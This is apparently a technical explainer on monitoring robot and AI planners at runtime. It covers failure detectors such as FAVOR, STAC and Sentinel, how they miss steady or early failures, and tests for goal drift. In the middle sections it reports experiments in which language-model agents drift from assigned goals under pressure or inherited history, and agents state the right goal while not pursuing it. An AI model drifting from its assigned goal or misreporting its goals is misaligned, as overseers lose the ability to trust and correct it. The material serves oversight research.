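In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) use the predicted future to correct the robot as well as to raise an alarm. Their system, FAVOR, runs on the inverse-dynamics version of Fast-WAM, which infers actions from predicted frames. If the scene departs from those frames, the actions may no longer apply.

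The robot plans and executes sixteen actions at a time, and FAVOR stores the frames the model predicted for the moments after actions 4, 8, 12 and 16. At each of these moments, a verifier compares the stored frame with the camera image. It also uses the actions the robot has just executed, the position in the plan and how the mismatch has developed. If its score passes a threshold, the program discards the remaining actions.

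The verifier separated failed from successful LIBERO runs with an AUC of 0.992. Simple distances between the stored and real images also did well, at 0.944 and 0.956. The difference was clearer when the researchers gave each detector a fixed threshold, set so that about 5% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The verifier then caught 97.1% of failures, and the simple distances caught 73.5% and 67.6%.

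These percentages are consistent with the verifier catching 33 of 34 failures. If so, its true detection rate could be as low as 85%, at 95% confidence. Only about 2% of runs failed, so at a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 21 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The AUC also uses the highest score in each run, which Qin and colleagues note may come only after the damage is irreversible.

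After an alarm, a vision-language model uses the stored frame and the current image to write a short command, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The world action model follows the command until the vision-language model judges that the scene matches the stored frame again or a limit is reached. The robot then returns to the original task.

Recovery barely raised the success rate, from 97.85% to 98.10% on LIBERO (ten more successes in 4,000 runs) and from 72.60% to 72.98% on LIBERO-Plus (about six more in 1,698). Simply replanning after the same alarms added about three successes on LIBERO and none on LIBERO-Plus. A robot that has drifted into an unfamiliar state may have no good plan for getting out of it, however early the alarm comes.

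The model also paid little attention to its instruction. When the researchers kept the image and random seed fixed and replaced the instruction with an empty one, the model's attention maps, which show the parts of the input it draws on, were nearly identical. To make it follow corrections, they had to exaggerate the instruction's effect at each denoising pass. If $v(\ell)$ is the model's output with the instruction and $v(\varnothing)$ its output without one, the program used

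$$v(\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[v(\ell)-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

With $\gamma$ at 1 (ordinary generation), the command "pick up the cup" hardly changed the predicted future. With $\gamma$ at 3, the arm left its old path but did not grasp the cup, and at 5 it did. This is one example from a single starting state, and attention maps are indirect evidence. Still, an overseer who tells a robot to change course should check that the new plan differs from the old one before relying on the command.

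The verifier would also have nothing to report if the plan predicted the mug going into the bin and the mug went there.

### STAC: measure how far the new plan departs from the old one

SGAC is slow because it has a large model make an extra plan just for the check. The mug robot makes a new plan every two steps anyway, so its overseer can compare successive plans with less computation. The best-developed method for this is STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024.

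STAC assumes that a plan made at time 0 makes sense only if the scene at time 2 is roughly what the planner's training would lead it to expect. If it is, the plan made at time 2 should agree with the earlier one about the steps they share. In an unfamiliar situation, those expectations are more likely to be wrong, and the plans keep changing. The researchers hypothesize that large changes tend to precede failure.

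Suppose the robot has to reach around the sugar bowl. The table shows how many centimetres to the left of the bowl's centre each plan puts the hand. Negative numbers mean the hand is to the right.

| Time step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made at time 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan made at time 2, small revision | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Plan made at time 2, large revision | −2 | −4 | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 |

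The squared distance between two plans is the sum of the squared differences over the six steps. It is 6 for the small revision and 448 for the large one. Two individually sampled plans can differ by chance, so STAC samples many plans at each time and compares the two groups.

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two draws of the six shared steps from the planner at time 0, and $y$ and $y'$ two draws from the planner at time 2. One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

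$$D=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)],\qquad \kappa(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

The similarity function $\kappa$ is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as the distance between plans grows, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. The first two terms measure how similar the draws are within each group, and the last subtracts the similarity between groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel and $D$ is 0.

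In the simplest case, the draws at time 0 are all identical to one another, and so are the draws at time 2. The formula then reduces to $2(1-e^{-d^2/\beta})$, where $d^2$ is the squared distance between the two plans. With $\beta=100$, the small revision gives $D=2(1-e^{-0.06})$, or 0.12. The large revision gives $2(1-e^{-4.48})$, or 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.

The distance also depends on which numbers are compared. Agia and colleagues leave out gripper commands because these are either on or off. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which uses STAC as a baseline, compares only positions. With either choice, a revision that made the mug robot open its hand two steps early would add nothing to the distance.

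### Estimate the sampling noise

An overseer can find out how much of a revision might be chance by drawing plans twice from one observation:

1. Restore a saved moment, with its camera image, instruction and any part of the old plan that the planner would normally receive.
2. Draw two groups of plans with different random seeds.
3. Calculate $D$ between the groups, over the same number of steps as in a real comparison.
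4. Repeat this at many moments in successful runs, and record the average and the high values.

The groups have the same scene and goal, so any distance between them is sampling noise. A real revision is evidence of something other than noise only if it is clearly larger than that distance.

The noise depends on how many plans are in each group. Suppose the planner passes the sugar bowl on the left half the time and on the right half the time, using the routes in the table above. If the program averages over every pair of draws, including each draw paired with itself, the average distance from chance alone is:

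| Plans in each group | Average $D$ from sampling noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.004 |

For this planner, moving both routes outwards by a centimetre would give a $D$ of about 0.06. That difference would be undetectable with one plan in each group, about twice the noise with 32, and easy to detect with 256. Agia and colleagues drew 256 plans on tasks with several good routes and 32 on the others. The program can draw them in parallel on a graphics processor.

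*ActProbe* (2026) needs less computation because it doesn't sample extra plans. It calculates the mean squared difference between the two plans the robot actually made, and also tracks the size of the planned movements. The robot's own route switches then count in full toward the difference, so the noise baseline matters more.

Drawing more plans doesn't remove every false signal. Suppose the cat sits down on the left of the bowl, and the planner switches from choosing each side half the time to always choosing the right. The distribution has really changed, and $D$ is 0.49, but the robot is only adapting sensibly. This may be why *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that STAC struggled on tasks where the range of good actions depended on what the robot saw, as it did in most of the study's tasks.

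The spread among plans generated from a single observation is also a poor failure detector by itself. Agia and colleagues tested it on a simulated task in which two robots close a box, and it caught only 26% of failures. A planner with two good routes produces widely spread plans even when everything is going well.

### Add up the revisions and set a threshold

STAC adds the distances together as the run goes on. If $\bar\pi_t$ is the old plan's distribution over the shared steps and $\tilde\pi_{t+k}$ the new plan's, the score after $j$ revisions is

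$$\eta_{jk}=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Adding up the revisions can reveal a robot that jitters throughout a run without making one large change. If the mug job takes 40 steps, the robot makes 20 plans and 19 revisions. If every revision is 0.12, the final score is about 2.2. If one is the large revision instead, the score is about 4.1. Nineteen moderate revisions of 0.25 would bring it to about 4.8.

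The threshold comes from successful runs. The overseer chooses a limit $\delta$ on the share of such runs that may trigger a false alarm, records the final scores of $M$ successful runs and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position

$$r=\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a 10% limit, $r$ is $20\times0.9=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score.

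This works because the score of a new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are ranked together. Its score exceeds the 18th smallest of the original scores only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

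The $M+1$ corrects for the small number of runs. A common default method for calculating a 90th percentile would put the threshold between the 17th and 18th scores, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), another failure detector, omits the correction, so the paper treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

A 5% limit also needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% limit at least 99. With 10 runs and a 5% limit, the formula gives the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. Agia and colleagues used the 95th percentile with only 10 successful runs for their real robot, so the 5% guarantee could not apply to that test.

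The running sum can take a long time to pass its threshold, even after a large revision. Suppose the threshold, the 18th smallest score, is 3.1 and the large revision comes first, at time 2. The score jumps to 1.98, but if the later revisions are small, it takes ten more of them to pass 3.1, which is another twenty steps, or half the job. An overseer who cares about sudden changes could also set a threshold for the largest single revision, but would have to divide the false-alarm limit between the two thresholds. Giving each a limit of 5% keeps the total at or below 10%.

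### What the threshold guarantees

The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. Because $D$ is never negative, the score never falls, so a run that passes the threshold at any point also ends above it. Limiting false alarms at the end therefore limits them throughout.

The new run has to resemble the ones that set the threshold. A threshold set on forty-step jobs is too low for an eighty-step job, which has about twice as many revisions to add up. The program should also reset the score for each new task. Otherwise, a robot that works all day would eventually trigger the alarm through ordinary revisions. If engineers change the planner or how often it replans, the overseer needs new runs and a new threshold.

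Real conditions also change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the surroundings and in how operators behave as reasons such guarantees don't strictly hold in use.

A 10% limit on false alarms holds on average over all the sets of 19 runs that the overseer might have recorded, so the rate for any one set can be higher. For a given set, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 23%. With 99 runs, the rate has the same chance of being above roughly 15%.

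The calculation uses no failed runs, so it puts no limit on how many failures the alarm will miss. It also doesn't limit false alarms when the robot succeeds under unusual conditions. An overseer has to measure both with test runs.

The choice of successful runs used to set the threshold affects the alarm's sensitivity. Agia and colleagues removed runs in which the robot succeeded but behaved badly, for example by jittering, because including them would have raised the threshold. They also tried setting the threshold with the human demonstrations the robot had learned from, which would have made new recordings unnecessary. This produced many more false alarms, probably because a robot makes more errors in situations its own actions lead to.

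### How well STAC finds erratic behaviour

In the box-closing task, the researchers made some boxes larger or smaller than those in training. STAC detected 99% of all failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of all successful runs and 7% of those with an unusual box. Detectors of unfamiliar images raised an alarm in every successful run with an unusual box, because they did not measure how well the robot was doing the task.

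Using groups of plans made a large difference here. A simpler method, which measured the distance from the old plan to the closest newly sampled plan, raised a false alarm in 73% of successful runs with the unusual boxes.

STAC detects failures as they develop but doesn't forecast them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a thesis that restates the method and results, lists this among the method's limitations. For failures with the unusual boxes, the alarm came after 14.7 seconds on average, in a task with a 24-second limit.

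Frequent replanning can also weaken the signal. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, with plans of sixteen steps, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot replanned after eight steps, 78% when it replanned after four and 61% when it replanned after two. The scene changes so little in two steps that successive plans look alike even when the robot is failing. The mug robot replans after two steps, so its overseer might do better to compare the plans made at times 0 and 4, which share four steps. Agia and colleagues did not test such a comparison.

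### Sentinel: catch a robot that is steadily wrong

A robot may fail without ever making a large revision to its plan, for example by heading smoothly for the wrong cupboard or by standing still and planning to stay still. Agia and colleagues therefore run STAC alongside a vision-language model in a system called Sentinel. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not. An alarm from either part stops the robot.

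The table shows the share of failures that each part caught. The last column is the share of successful runs in which Sentinel raised a false alarm.

| Test | STAC alone | Vision-language model alone | Sentinel | Sentinel's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly steady failures | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth, mostly steady failures | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
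| Pushing a real chair under a table | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the cloth task, the robot tended to let go before it reached the object. It did so smoothly, and STAC missed almost all of these failures. Across the two tests with mostly steady failures, STAC caught 44% of the failures and Sentinel caught 93%. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so its percentages are rough.

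The vision-language model needed the video. Given only the latest image in the box-closing task, GPT-4o judged every successful run to be a failure. Results also varied between models. GPT-4o worked best on the box, but it raised a false alarm in 95% of successful runs with the cloth. For the cloth, the researchers instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took a majority vote over three prompts. Newer models would probably do better than these 2024 ones, but an overseer should still test the chosen model on the robot's own tasks.

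GPT-4o, the vision-language model, took 14 seconds on average to reply, and the researchers consulted it only twice per run. If the mug robot takes ten steps a second, it finishes a forty-step job in four seconds, so the reply would arrive after the mug was in the bin. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because steady failures are usually less urgent than erratic ones. That is reasonable for a robot that has stalled, but not for one that is steadily carrying a knife towards someone's hand. A fast screen has to catch that failure before the movement starts.

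## Tell a change of goal from ordinary replanning

Halfway through the job, the mug robot revises its plan, and the new path turns away from the shelf. STAC can measure the size of the revision but can't identify its cause. The robot may be avoiding the cat, or it may now be heading for the bin. A small revision doesn't rule out a new goal. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026), a paper on inferring what a robot's human operator intends, notes that even a smooth movement can lead towards a new goal.

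### Four causes of a revision

When a plan changes, the planner may have drawn different random numbers. It may have a new observation, such as an image of the cat, or it may have corrected its model of the world, for example after finding the mug heavier than expected. Or its objective may have changed.

Correcting a planner's model can change its route a good deal, even when the task and the random starting noise stay the same. *Belief-Overlap Partial Inversion* (2026) describes a planner for a humanoid robot that moves a cart and estimates the cart's properties as it goes. When the task was to move one metre to the left, the planner produced different paths from the same starting noise, depending on the stiffness of the rear wheels. In another example, updated estimates turned a nearly straight path into a curved one.

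Some planners log information that hints at why they replanned. The planner in *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) makes a new plan from scratch when the robot's actual state is too unlikely under the old plan, or when the plan's estimated value changes too much. If the state triggered the replanning, something unexpected probably happened. A change in estimated value is harder to interpret, because it could come from a new observation or a changed objective.

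A change of objective counts as goal drift only if nobody asked for it. If the owner tells a robot to put a mug in the sink instead of on the shelf, the change is legitimate. A false belief can also look like drift. A robot that mistakes the bin for the shelf will carry the mug to the bin even though its objective hasn't changed, and engineers would have to fix its vision.

### Where the goal enters the planner

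If nobody retrains a system during a run, its weights stay the same, so its objective can change only through something else that reaches the planner. The candidates depend on the design:

| Planner | Source of the goal | What could change it during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser with steering | The return estimate | A different estimate, or a different target given to it |
| Diffuser with a fixed end state | The last state in the plan | A different stored target |
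| Diffusion policy without instructions | The demonstrations it learned from | The camera images and any plan carried over |
| World action model | The instruction and the training data | The instruction, the images, any memory and any plan carried over |
| MuZero | The rewards in training, through its learned estimates | The position in the game |
| Language agent | The prompt and the training data | Anything in its history |

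The same task can use different entry points. For example, *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) tests maze planners both with steering and with a fixed end state.

An overseer should first compare the inputs that a program can check exactly. If the stored target is the same at step 20 as at step 0, nobody has swapped it. An unchanged instruction is weaker evidence that the goal is the same, because some planners, such as the one by Qin and colleagues, seem to make little use of the instruction.

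The remaining places to look are the robot's memory and any plan it carries over. A language agent usually carries over far more, because its earlier actions stay in its history and influence its next action.

### Goal drift in language agents

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four language models managed a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt that holds the developer's standing instructions, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Different stocks served the two goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was pursuing.

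The researchers then sent the agent news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch. They scored drift as how much smaller a share of the budget the agent spent on the right stocks than in a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

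Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after pursuing another. In a second experiment, the prompt told the agent to seek profit for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back, even when the profit phase lasted 64 simulated quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters.

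Agents drifted more through inaction than through action. They often bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the old ones. If the mug robot drifted like this, its plan would stay the same when it should have changed, so an overseer who looks only for large revisions would miss the drift.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt does not explain it. When they filled that phase with meaningless replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

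*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

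In the longest handover, which followed a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Arike and colleagues had found that agents' statements about their goals matched their measured drift. Menon and colleagues' results show that an agent can also name the right goal and fail to pursue it, so asking an agent about its goal is an easy but insufficient check.

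The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over a run that had drifted under pressure. Each stock-trading test used ten random seeds, and each emergency-room test used five. Current models may also resist drift better than these 2025 ones. Still, the experiment shows that a model that would not have drifted by itself can drift when it continues from a history that contains drift.

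Some long runs go wrong in other ways. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, lists context compaction as another cause of drift. A program shortens the agent's history to save space, which can remove something the agent needed. The survey also describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how full the model's context window was.

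### Losing the commitment or losing track of the object

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides goal drift into two failures. In commitment drift, the intention is no longer part of what the agent is working from. The mug robot starts wiping the table and never returns to the mug. In binding drift, the intention remains, but the agent loses track of what it refers to. The robot still intends to put "the mug" on the shelf but picks up a different mug.

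The remedies differ too. A program can store the commitment and present it again at every step. That won't help if the agent no longer knows which mug it refers to, so the program also has to keep a record of the object.

Arjmandi tested this with a language agent that plays puzzle games. One part of the system stored the plan, and another linked goals to objects. Without the plan store, the abandonment score rose from 0 to its maximum of 1, while errors about objects stayed at 0. Without the link between goals and objects, neither score changed, because ordinary code still controlled where each action landed.

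The result is weaker than it looks because it comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the score could be calculated in only two of the three runs without the plan store. In those two runs, the program still worked out a plan for scoring but didn't show it to the agent, so the score of 1 partly reflects that the agent couldn't follow a plan it never received. Binding drift never appeared, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't show how often either failure occurs.

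### Supervisors trained to correct drift

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a second language model to supervise a search agent. After each step, the supervisor reads the task and the history and quickly decides whether to step in. If so, it reasons at greater length and writes an intervention. To train it, the researchers returned to saved points in the agent's runs, continued from each one with several interventions and with none, and compared the final scores.

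Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100, with about one intervention per task. An untrained supervisor raised it by only 1.8 points. When the researchers moved the supervisor to a team of five agents, the untrained version lowered the score by 1.0 point, or by 7.1 if it stepped in at every handover, while the trained version raised it by 3.9 and 5.3 points respectively. A capable general model won't necessarily make a good supervisor without training.

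These task scores don't measure how accurately the supervisor detects drift. Shen and colleagues use "drift" for any subgoal that crowds out the main task, such as searching for a film again after finding the name of its actress. After training, the quick judgement picked out moments when an intervention would change the score most, for better or worse. The supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent it supervised, so some of the gain may come from good advice about the search.

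A monitor can also read the agent's activations. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports probes that predicted failure three steps in advance on simulated household tasks, with an AUC of 0.989. But an agent can fail for many reasons besides drift. Other probes in the paper identified the agent's current task with 83.4% balanced accuracy. These may be closer to what an overseer needs, since a change in the identified task could mean that the agent is no longer pursuing the assigned one.

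### Compare the plan with what each goal would predict

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to the same place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. People choose between such explanations by asking which goal would make the behaviour sensible. Inverse planning does this mathematically, using a model of how an agent plans for each goal to work backwards from the behaviour to the goal.

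Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), base the comparison on cost. For each possible goal $G$, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$ and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second, then

$$\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(\text{not }O\mid G)}=e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. When it is large, even a small detour counts heavily against a goal.

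In one example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals, labelled A to F. After six steps, the observed path adds 3.17 to the cost of reaching A but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching C. With $\beta$ at 1, the path is about 7.6 times as probable if the goal is C as if it is A. The agent is heading for E, but E becomes the clear favourite only after step 11. An overseer should therefore expect a wrong goal to look most probable for a while in some runs.

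Their tests on six kinds of problem show a similar delay. In a word-building puzzle with 20 possible words, an average of six words tied for most likely after the program had processed a tenth of the actions. Once it had processed half, the true goal was among the most likely in every test that used an optimal planner.

A stored plan should help, because it includes steps that the robot hasn't yet taken. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give a version of the calculation that suits a robot that replans. They model an agent that plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and plans again when it reaches the end of its plan or meets something unexpected. The probability of each new plan $p_t$ depends on the current state $s_t$, the previous plan $p_{t-1}$ and the goal $g$. The mug robot's overseer can read the robot's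 plans instead of having to guess them from its behaviour, as the observer in their model does.

Let $g_0$ be the assigned goal and $g_1$ a rival, such as putting the mug in the bin. After $n$ revisions,

$$\frac{P(g_1\mid\text{plans})}{P(g_0\mid\text{plans})}=\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_0)}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(p_t\mid s_t,p_{t-1},g_1)}{P(p_t\mid s_t,p_{t-1},g_0)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds of the rival, before the overseer looked at any revisions. Each revision multiplies those odds by its own ratio.

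This approach also helps distinguish bad planning from a changed goal. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its only key too early and can never reach the gem. Their program still infers the right goal, because an agent with limited foresight could plausibly make that mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose a revision makes the mug robot's trip to the shelf 4 centimetres longer than necessary, but would make a trip to the bin only 1 centimetre longer than necessary. If $\beta$ is 0.135 per centimetre, the revision is roughly $e^{0.135\times3}$, or 1.5, times as probable under the bin goal. Suppose also that the overseer starts with odds of 1 to 99 on the bin, and that every later revision favours the bin by the same ratio:

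| Revisions | Combined ratio | Probability of the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 10.3% |
| 9 | 38.4 | 28.0% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 46.6% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 56.7% |

After six revisions the bin is still unlikely to be the goal, and it passes even odds only at the twelfth. Weak evidence adds up, but the whole mug job has only 19 revisions. In many of them the ratio would be close to 1, because the robot has to reach for the mug whichever goal it has.

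The answer depends heavily on $\beta$. If it were twice as large, each revision would multiply the odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and the probability that the bin is the goal would reach 57% after six revisions. An overseer should estimate $\beta$ from runs where the goal is known, by measuring how far the planner's normal routes depart from the shortest ones.

Each ratio also has to measure only what the new plan adds to the last. Suppose the program keeps each of the mug robot's plans close to the previous one. One turn towards the bin will then appear in several successive plans, but the later plans only repeat it. Given the previous plan, these later plans are about equally probable under both goals, so their ratios should be close to 1. If only the first of six revisions contains new evidence, the bin's probability is 1.5%, not 10.3%.

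A single error in the overseer's model can also affect many revisions. If a chair blocks the direct route to the shelf and the model leaves it out, every revision that goes around the chair will seem to favour the bin. Multiplying the ratios then makes the overseer more confident each time the same mistake is repeated.

The formula also assumes that the robot has had one goal throughout. Suppose the first ten revisions each favoured the shelf by 1.5 to 1, and then the goal changed. The formula would need 22 revisions in the other direction to bring the bin to even odds. A model that allows the goal to switch before any revision, with a chance of about 1% over the whole job, would still need 15, by which time the job would already be over.

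The rival goal may not be on the overseer's list. The robot helper in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) infers that a person has switched goals when none of the action sequences it is tracking fits any goal it knows. If one still fits, it can't be sure the person has switched. The mug robot's overseer could likewise raise an alarm when a plan is improbable under every listed goal. The program in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) goes further and proposes goals as it watches. For example, when someone stacks a block lettered I on one lettered N, it suggests that the person might be spelling "pink".

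### Control tests

An overseer can also investigate a suspicious revision by running the planner on saved inputs without letting the robot move. Each test needs many plans, because a single plan could differ by chance.

**Replay an old observation.** Give the planner the camera image from before the revision, but keep its current memory and history. Then do the reverse, with the new image and the old memory. In this invented example, the table shows the share of plans that head for the bin:

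| | Old memory | Current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old image | 2% | 60% |
| New image | 3% | 62% |

The change came from something in the robot's memory, because the new image alone made almost no difference. If the bottom row had been high and the top row low, the image would have been responsible. The test shows where the change came from but not whether it was legitimate, since the memory may contain a new request from the owner. A planner with no memory can't fail the test in this way, because an old image always leads to the same range of plans.

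**The overseer can compare where the old and new plans end.** If the route has changed but still ends at the shelf, ordinary replanning is the likelier explanation. If it now ends at the bin, the overseer has more reason to suspect a new goal, although the shelf might just be full. A plan of eight actions often won't reach either place. The overseer can then continue the run in a simulator, though this adds the simulator's own errors. For a language agent, checking the last item on its written plan may be enough.

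The overseer can **restate the instruction** word for word and draw new plans. If the new plans return to the shelf, the instruction had probably lost its influence. If they don't, the planner may be responding to a real obstacle, or instructions may not affect its plans at all. To tell these apart, the overseer can try a clearly different instruction, such as "put the mug on the floor", and see whether the plans change.

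Menon and colleagues' results show why a failed restatement is ambiguous. They ran agents with a profit goal for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to demand lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not. In another test, a more explicit prompt greatly helped GPT-5 mini but made little difference to most other models.

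Together, the tests should produce different patterns for different causes:

| Cause | More draws from the new image | Old image, current memory | Planned destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Both routes appear | Both routes appear | Usually the same |
| New observation | The new route persists | The old route returns | Usually the same |
| Corrected world model | The new route persists | The new route persists, if the correction is in memory | Usually the same |
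| Changed objective | The new route persists | The new route persists, if the change is in memory | Usually different |

These patterns follow from how the planners work, and nobody seems to have measured how reliable they are.

### No direct test found for robot plans

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment on whether plan revisions reveal goal drift in diffusion planners or other receding-horizon systems. The closest work found, *Drift is a Sampling Error* (Chen, Long and Shang, 2026), studies robot models that lose track of an instruction during a long task and take actions that look reasonable one at a time but don't achieve it. The warning sign it uses is high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many actions. When entropy passes a threshold, the program searches for a better sequence of actions. On a set of two-armed tasks, this raised one model's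 success rate by 15.2 percentage points, to 47.4%.

The study measured task success, not how often high entropy coincided with drift. It also looked at uncertainty within one decision, not differences between successive plans. A robot confidently heading for the bin would have low entropy and wouldn't trigger the search.

A direct test would not be hard to set up. Engineers could change the mug robot's instruction from the shelf to the bin partway through half of the runs. In the other half, they could place obstacles that force equally large revisions on the way to the shelf. They could then measure how accurately and how soon an observer who sees only the plans and images can identify the runs with a new goal. A switched instruction is only a stand-in for drift, which may be more gradual, but a method that failed this test would be unlikely to detect drift.

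### A wrong goal may cause no revisions at all

Suppose that in every training kitchen the shelf was to the left of the sink. The robot may have learned to put mugs to the left of the sink, which gave the right result each time. If so, in a new kitchen with a bin in that place, every plan it makes, including the first, will put mugs in the bin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The goal was wrong before the run began and didn't change during it, so an alarm based on revisions has nothing to detect.

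Replaying an old observation won't help, since the old plans were wrong too. The result also depends on how the overseer calculates the probability of a plan under the assigned goal. If the overseer uses the robot's own planner with the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", a plan that leads to the bin will look normal. With a separate model of the kitchen that includes distances to the real shelf and the real bin, the overseer would count even the first plan as evidence that the robot's goal is the bin.

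Engineers can look for such goals before the robot goes into use by breaking the patterns in the training data. For example, they could move the shelf to the right of the sink, put the bin on the left and read the robot's first plan. They can only test patterns they think of. Arike and colleagues' experiments on language agents are of little help here because the goals were given in a prompt, not acquired in training. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

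### How would a much stronger diffusion planner fail?

In online discussions of AI safety, people have disagreed about whether a powerful diffusion planner would produce unrealistic plans or realistic plans for the wrong goal. Those who expect unrealistic plans compare the planner to a program that searches for the image a face detector rates most highly. That image can score higher than any real face while looking nothing like one. Likewise, a planner that searches hard enough for a high estimated return might find a plan that scores well because of errors in the estimate.

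The other side replies that a diffusion planner has to produce plans that resemble its training data as well as score highly, so more computation should make its plans more realistic. On this view, the danger is a return estimate that fails to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The planner would then produce a workable plan for something terrible, much as an image generator might return a lifelike picture of a corpse when asked for a happy person.

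The disagreement turns partly on how hard the return estimate steers the plan. A steered planner roughly favours plans $\tau$ with a high value of

$$\log p(\tau)+\alpha J(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the plan is given the training data, $J(\tau)$ is its estimated return and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. Suppose a sensible plan has a log plausibility of −10 and an estimated return of 5, while a plan that exploits an error has −40 and 20. With $\alpha$ at 1, the totals are −5 and −20, so the sensible plan wins. With $\alpha$ at 3, they are 5 and 20, and the other plan wins.

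The two sides also disagree about unfamiliar situations. The first side argues that a general-purpose planner would meet conditions far outside its training, where neither its estimates of what is plausible nor its return estimate can be trusted. It adds that a planner confined to actions people would take could not do much that people can't. The second side answers that the planner could learn from simulated futures as well as human examples. It says developers could also keep retraining the return estimate as the planner improves, and test the system in simulation first.

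Both failures seem possible, and we can't tell from experiments on today's planners which would be more common in much stronger ones. Lee and colleagues found that Diffuser already makes some unrealistic plans, such as routes through walls. A realistic plan for the wrong goal is harder for an overseer to catch, because it would pass Lee and colleagues' feasibility test.

### Stop the system and call a person

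When a screen rejects a plan because the mug would hit a laptop, it is reasonable to ask for another plan. The mistake is in the route, and a new sample or camera image may correct it. But if the overseer suspects that the goal is wrong, a new plan from the same system is likely to serve the same wrong goal.

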